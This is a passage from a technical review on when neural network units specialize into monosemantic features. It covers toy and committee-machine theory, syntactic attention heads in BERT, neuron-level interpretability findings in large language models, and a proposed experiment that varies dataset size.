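| 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 | 28% |
| 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.7 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Without a bias, a neuron passes the 50% mark only if about 93% of its squared weight lies along the mean. That leaves little squared weight for the direction used in prediction. A negative bias helps because it keeps the neuron inactive on most inputs from other clusters.

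A gated unit largely avoids the conflict because its gate can point along the mean and its value along the predictive direction. A ReGLU unit of this kind has an activation score of 84% without a bias and over 99% with a gate bias of −0.25. This may be why nearly all the specialized ReGLU neurons were monosemantic.

The bias also matters in the older toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, which had to recover 512 sparse features from 64 inputs. With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. When Jermyn and colleagues started the biases near −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

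Those networks were trained on fresh examples in every batch, so the polysemantic ones did not lack data. Jermyn and colleagues lean towards the view that the networks settled in different minima of the loss. If so, more data would not have separated the mixed neurons, but a different initialization could have prevented the mixing.

### The activation score in a committee machine

The test of whether a unit fires only when its feature is present doesn't apply to a committee machine, because every feature is present in every input. A ReLU unit still fires on half of all inputs even after the Δ that Afanah and Rosenow calculate has risen from 0 to nearly 1.

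As a substitute, one could assign each input to the teacher feature with the largest projection and treat these groups as clusters. A ReLU unit that represents exactly one feature would score 77% in a committee with four features but only 13% in one with 100, where it would fail the 50% test. The score falls because the unit responds to its own feature even when another feature is larger.

The hidden manifold model of Goldt and colleagues has more realistic inputs, but its overlaps also measure what a unit tracks, not how selectively it fires. The theory of the specialization transition can therefore predict the weight score, but predicting the activation score would require a solvable model in which features are sometimes absent.

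### How each neuron settles on one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that neurons specialize in a simplified version of their problem. It has J clusters and 2J inputs. The cluster means have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, so the clusters overlap heavily. In every cluster, the target is the same cubic function, (z³ − 3z)/√6, of that cluster's predictive coordinate z. The network has ReLU units without biases, and starts with very small random input weights and output weights of zero. It follows the gradient of the error averaged over all possible inputs, which amounts to unlimited data.

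Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each output weight takes the sign of the correlation between its neuron's activation and the target. The neuron's weight vector then turns in whatever direction strengthens that correlation. For a weight vector of length 1, the correlation is proportional to

−Σᵢ bᵢ · φ(bᵢ) · ρᵢ³,

where bᵢ is the component along the mean of cluster i, ρᵢ is the component along its predictive direction, and φ is the standard Gaussian density.

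Within cluster i, the mean shifts the neuron's input by bᵢ, which acts like a bias and gives the ReLU a cubic part. If bᵢ is zero, the ReLU is centered on its input and has no cubic part, so it cannot correlate with a cubic target and the cluster contributes nothing to this sum.

Because ρᵢ is cubed, a neuron strengthens the correlation by concentrating on one cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that every positive maximum involves a single cluster and that any mixture of clusters is unstable. Each neuron's direction therefore comes arbitrarily close to the plane of one cluster from almost every random start, if the initial weights are small enough.

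Each neuron is equally likely to end up with any cluster, independently of the other neurons. With J clusters and J · ln(J/η) neurons, the probability that every cluster has at least one neuron is at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, 196 neurons are enough.

These neurons are specialized but not monosemantic. At the maximum, the component along the predictive direction has size 0.89 and the component along the mean has size 0.46. By symmetry, half of the neurons point towards their cluster's mean and half point away from it. With 25 clusters, the activation score is 7.6% for neurons that point towards the mean and 1.9% for those that point away. The neurons that point away fire less on their own cluster than on any other. With three or more clusters, no neuron in either group would pass the 50% test. Abedsoltan and colleagues don't claim that they would, and treat monosemanticity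 as a separate property that they measure only in experiments.

The theorem covers early training, before the network's output becomes large. It does not guarantee that neurons stay specialized afterwards, and most active ReLU neurons in the experiments were not specialized at the end. The cubic target also has no linear part, so its neurons have no common direction to learn first, whereas the units of a committee machine do. Two of the four functions in the experiments, the sine and the hyperbolic tangent, have a linear part.

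### A feature that no neuron learns

Plain networks do not find every feature of clustered data. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which the target in each cluster depends on that cluster's own direction and may also depend on a shared one. In the paper's main example, the shared direction affects the target with a plus sign in one cluster, a minus sign in another and not at all in the rest.

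At the start of training, a neuron responds almost equally to all clusters, so the pulls towards the shared direction nearly cancel. Meanwhile, the neuron begins to align with one or more of the cluster-specific directions, which prevents it from ever turning towards the shared one. Kawata and colleagues proved this for a network that follows the average gradient, so here too more data would not help. A mixture of experts, in which a trained router sends inputs to separate small networks, learns both kinds of direction because each expert eventually receives inputs only from its own cluster.

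This doesn't contradict the experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, whose data contain no shared direction with opposite effects. Both papers find that neurons in a plain network align with cluster-specific features, but a network full of specialized neurons may still be missing a feature that matters in several clusters.

### Specialized weights save data

In a second theorem, Abedsoltan and colleagues compare networks with kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs. One of these, the Recursive Feature Machine, learns which input directions matter but applies the same weighting to every input. It works badly when different directions matter in different clusters. With many equally common clusters, the learned weighting averages over them and gives every predictive direction equal weight, so it cannot distinguish which direction to use for a given input.

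The theorem assumes that the first J coordinates identify the cluster without noise and that the target is the same bounded, non-constant function of limited steepness in every cluster. Under these assumptions, a two-layer ReLU network needs only about J⁷ examples for its error to approach zero as J grows. Kernel methods that treat all directions alike keep a nonzero error even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of J. The Recursive Feature Machine does too, even when given the ideal weighting in advance.

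For 25 clusters, J⁷ is about six billion, but the experiment used only 500,000 examples, so the bound is not a useful estimate of how much data a network needs in practice. The theorem also applies to the network that best fits the training data under a limit on its weights, which gradient descent may not find.

The proof constructs an accurate network of this kind from pairs of specialized neurons. The two neurons in each pair have different thresholds on their own cluster. On every other cluster, they respond identically and cancel in the output, although each still fires on half of the inputs. The proved advantage over kernel methods therefore relies on aligned weights and does not require monosemantic neurons.

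With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine did about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, it lost most of its lead over an ordinary kernel, while the networks stayed ahead of both. With enough data, the networks also outperformed ordinary kernels fitted separately to each true cluster.

### Whether specialization has a data threshold

None of these results show whether the neurons specialize at a sharp threshold in the amount of data. In the experiments with up to 50 clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained on 20,000, 50,000, 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 examples, but they report the weight and activation scores only for 500,000. For the smaller training sets they report only the test error, which can fall for reasons other than specialization. The first theorem assumes unlimited data, and the second gives an amount of data that is sufficient for specialization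 but doesn't show that specialization fails with less.

For a ReLU network with 40 inputs, the five training sets range from 0.12 to 3.1 examples per first-layer weight. Committee-machine thresholds at low noise fall within that range, although they may not apply to networks with far more units than features. Scoring the networks trained on the smaller sets would be a first test that takes little effort. Distinguishing a jump from a steep rise would then require more training-set sizes around any change, several independent data sets and networks of different widths.

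The two scores are worth plotting separately, because a neuron can align with its cluster's plane before its bias falls or its weights turn towards the cluster mean and make it selective. The weight score could then have a threshold like the one for Δ, while the activation score rose gradually or at a different amount of data.

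## Evidence from trained language models

The clearest sign of a data threshold in a language model comes from attention heads rather than neurons. Current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. An attention head computes how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on each of the others, then passes on a weighted average of their contents. Swapping two heads in a layer along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, as with the hidden units of a committee machine.

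### Syntactic heads in BERT

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, asked how much data attention heads need before they track grammar. They trained BERT-Small, a small version of a Google model that learns to fill in masked words, with four layers of eight heads each. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. They trained five models from random weights at each size. They masked the same words throughout training so that a model could not get new examples from text it had already seen.

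The heads were scored on 1,000 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked each word's grammatical parent. In "the dog barked", for example, the parent of "the" is "dog". A head's prediction for each word is the other word most strongly linked to it by attention. The score is the fraction of parents that the best single head predicts correctly.

This score rises sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, somewhere between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, and the error on new text changes abruptly along with it. The five models also differ most from each other near the rise, as expected near a continuous transition.

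Each model's score comes from the point in training where its error on new text was lowest. Models with little data overfit early, so their heads may have scored badly only because they had trained for less time. To check this, Catteau and colleagues followed longer runs on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, and saw the sudden rise in the score only when the dataset was large enough. The rise also appeared across an eightfold range of learning rates, although its exact position can depend on the learning rate.

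A single good head is enough to produce a high score, so the score doesn't show whether different heads handle different relations. A head that finds most parents must handle many kinds of grammatical relation, so it is a poor example of a unit with one feature. Separate scores for the four most common relations, each based on the best head for that relation, are closer to a test of specialization. All four scores rose at about the same dataset size.

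The rise comes very early by the standards of committee machines. With 15% of the tokens masked, 60,000 sequences give about 1.15 million words to predict, while BERT-Small has about 12.6 million weights outside its token embeddings. That is less than 0.1 examples per weight, whereas a wide ReLU committee needs at least 0.57 even without noise. The comparison is loose, because a masked word carries much more information than a single number and a syntactic head uses only a small share of the weights.

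### A solvable attention model

Catteau and colleagues also solved a simple attention model in which the transition can be calculated. Each input is a sequence of L tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal made up of a few fixed directions, the features. The task is to output that token. Head h has a single trainable vector kₕ, and the layer's output is

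f(X) = (1/H) · Σₕ Σₗ aₕₗ Xₗ, where aₕₗ is proportional to exp(kₕ·Xₗ/√D).

The first version has two heads and two features. One feature always has the same sign, so both heads can use it the same way. The other flips sign at random from one sequence to the next. A head that points along the flipping feature attends to the relevant token when the sign is positive but to other tokens when it is negative. To use this feature, the two heads must point in opposite directions along it.

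| State | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Do the heads differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Same for both heads | Zero | No |
| Different but unspecialized | Same for both heads | Zero | Yes, in directions without signal |
| Specialized | Same for both heads | Opposite signs | Yes |

With enough weight decay, the heads go directly from the symmetric to the specialized state as the amount of data increases. This is a continuous phase transition, with a kink in the error at a definite number of sequences per input dimension. With weak decay, the heads first diverge by fitting chance features of the training sample. This state corresponds to the memorization state in committee machines, and it delays specialization. Two heads may therefore have visibly different attention patterns even though neither has learned anything about the task that the other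 lacks.

The second version has several features of unequal strength, and each varies in sign and size. The heads recover the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, as in wide networks with unequal output weights. Each feature has its own recovery threshold. Below the first threshold, more data can raise the error on new inputs because the heads are fitting noise.

The calculation uses the replica method and assumes replica symmetry, which nobody has proved for this model. But in simulations with 2,000 to 6,000 input dimensions, training from random weights reached the predicted states. The simulations showed no sign of the long delays that occur in wide committees, but those delays grow with the number of units, and these models had only two or four heads.

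When weight decay is strong, the threshold has a simple form. Let m be the heads' overlap with the strongest feature, α the number of sequences per input dimension (twice the number per weight with two heads), and λ the strength of the decay. Near m = 0, the training objective is a constant plus

½(λ − αC)m²,

where C measures how steeply the average error falls as the heads begin to align. Alignment lowers the objective once α exceeds λ/C. In online training without weight decay, the overlap grows as exp(Cτ), where τ is training time, so the same C also sets how long specialization takes. Catteau and colleagues conclude that some sudden drops in loss during training may reflect an underlying data threshold.

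The link holds in this limit, but doubling λ also doubles the threshold. The heads specialize only once there is enough data to outweigh the weight decay, even though a smaller amount may already contain the necessary information. Such a threshold is therefore weak evidence that units stay mixed because the features cannot yet be identified.

### How well the model matches BERT

The teacher-student model resembles BERT only qualitatively. In both, a score stays low and then climbs over a narrow range of dataset sizes. But BERT has several layers, its features are unknown, and one cannot tell from a single network size whether the rise would sharpen into a true transition in larger networks.

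The order of learning doesn't obviously match the model either. The model predicts separate thresholds for features of different strengths, but the four grammatical relations appeared together. They may depend on a shared ability, or their thresholds may be less than 3,000 sequences apart, which is the spacing between most of the datasets.

A second experiment fits the prediction better. Catteau and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the last. With more training data, the network used more of the groups. The experimenters knew the right answer in advance, as with a teacher network, but they measured the transformer's predictions rather than the features of individual heads.

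### What researchers now find in neurons

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers are its closest equivalent to a committee machine's hidden units. For several years, most interpretability researchers considered these neurons too mixed to study individually, since many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that this makes the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, and instead trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a layer's activity using many more features than the layer has neurons.

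Several groups have since gone back to studying individual neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Under this method, a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two single-job poles instead of one mixed neuron.

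The figure also depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to this kind of expansion into related concepts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuit it was part of at the time. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic. Given a short description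 of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a vague description of the topic might be enough to rule out random text.

Shone and Dunlap studied the outputs of MLP neurons. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

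One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the model retrieves the author of the fourth Gospel and when it retrieves John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic from its activations, but its contribution is the same in both cases. The 1% figure therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input, which is the property that the activation measures for toy networks test.

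Neurons also seem useful in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

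### The case that features are spread across neurons

A neuron can have one function even if the model needs many neurons to process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12% when the total included neurons outside the selected experts.

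The same measurements raise a doubt about how selective neurons are in mixture-of-experts models. In two of these models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to their expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, instead of the router, grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this comparison on the model in Tigges and colleagues' study, where routing depends much less on the token.

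Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is compatible with monosemantic neurons, because a fact about a city might draw on separate neurons for the city's country, language and landmarks without having a neuron of its own.

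Superposition may also occur mainly outside the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, and argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

Other researchers doubt how much the new work explains. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His estimate is about whole models, so it could be true even if most neurons had simple descriptions.

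### Why the neuron findings do not test the transition

Language models have no known teacher, so a neuron's function is a label that a person or another model chooses after looking at the neuron's behavior. A neuron that had memorized a group of similar training passages might also get a clear label.

Neither Cammarata nor Shone and Dunlap varied the amount of training data. They studied finished models, which are normally trained on many more tokens than they have weights. If there is a threshold, these models are probably well past it, so the committee-machine account would predict mostly clean neurons. But one would expect the same result if neurons were clean at every dataset size.

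The image network InceptionV1 shows that more data is not the only remedy for uninterpretable neurons. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original version. After improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a committee machine, the amount of data needed for specialization depends on the activation function, so more data might also have helped the original architecture.

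Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If all the versions trained on the same images, the number of examples per weight varied greatly without any obvious loss of legibility, which is some evidence against a threshold within that range. However, the larger networks also had more neurons available for each concept, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer examples per weight.

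### A dataset-size test for neurons

The missing experiment is to train one architecture on nested datasets and plot the selectivity of its neurons against the number of examples per weight. Starting with the BERT set-up would take little compute. Scoring BERT-Small's 8,192 MLP neurons at each dataset size would show whether their selectivity changes along with the syntactic heads.

A full test would need a wider range of dataset sizes. The collection from which Catteau and colleagues drew their training sets has about 9 million sequences. Splitting it in half and building a series of nested datasets from each half would allow up to about 7 masked words per weight, which covers the low-noise thresholds of ReLU committees. Training would have to last longer than the original experiment's 10,000 steps, which would not get through either half even once. Recording the scores throughout each run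 would help distinguish the effects of too little data from those of too little training.

The text used to examine the neurons should stay the same for every model and not appear in any training set. If the text changed along with the training data, a neuron could appear to become more selective without changing. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that conclusions about neurons depend on the prompts and documents researchers use, and suggests including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

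Measuring selectivity requires at least two metrics, one for what activates a neuron and one for what the neuron adds to the output. Researchers should choose the cutoffs for weak activations before looking at the results. Even then, selectivity alone could not distinguish learned features from memorized passages.

Comparing students trained on two separate series of datasets can reveal Δ without access to the teacher's weights. In a wide committee machine, matching units in two students have an overlap of δ if the students trained on the same sample, but only Δ² if they trained on separate samples.

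To compare two language models, one would match their neurons by their activations on the same text, because the networks may use different internal coordinates. The best match among thousands of neurons will be fairly good by chance, so one should use untrained networks as a baseline. If neurons became selective at the same dataset size at which they began to match between models trained on separate samples, that would look like specialization. Selective neurons that matched only between models trained on the same sample would look more like memorization.

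Repeating the experiment at several widths would help show what sets the threshold. If the threshold depends on examples per weight, a wider network should need more data before its neurons specialize. If neurons respond to several features because there are too few neurons, a wider network should have more specialized neurons at the same dataset size.

Changing the activation function would test a more distinctive prediction. Committee theory predicts that, as training data increases, selectivity rises gradually with GELU, which BERT uses, and jumps with sigmoidal units, although biases could blur the difference. If selectivity improved with more data for an unrelated reason, we would have little reason to expect the shape of the curve to change in this way.
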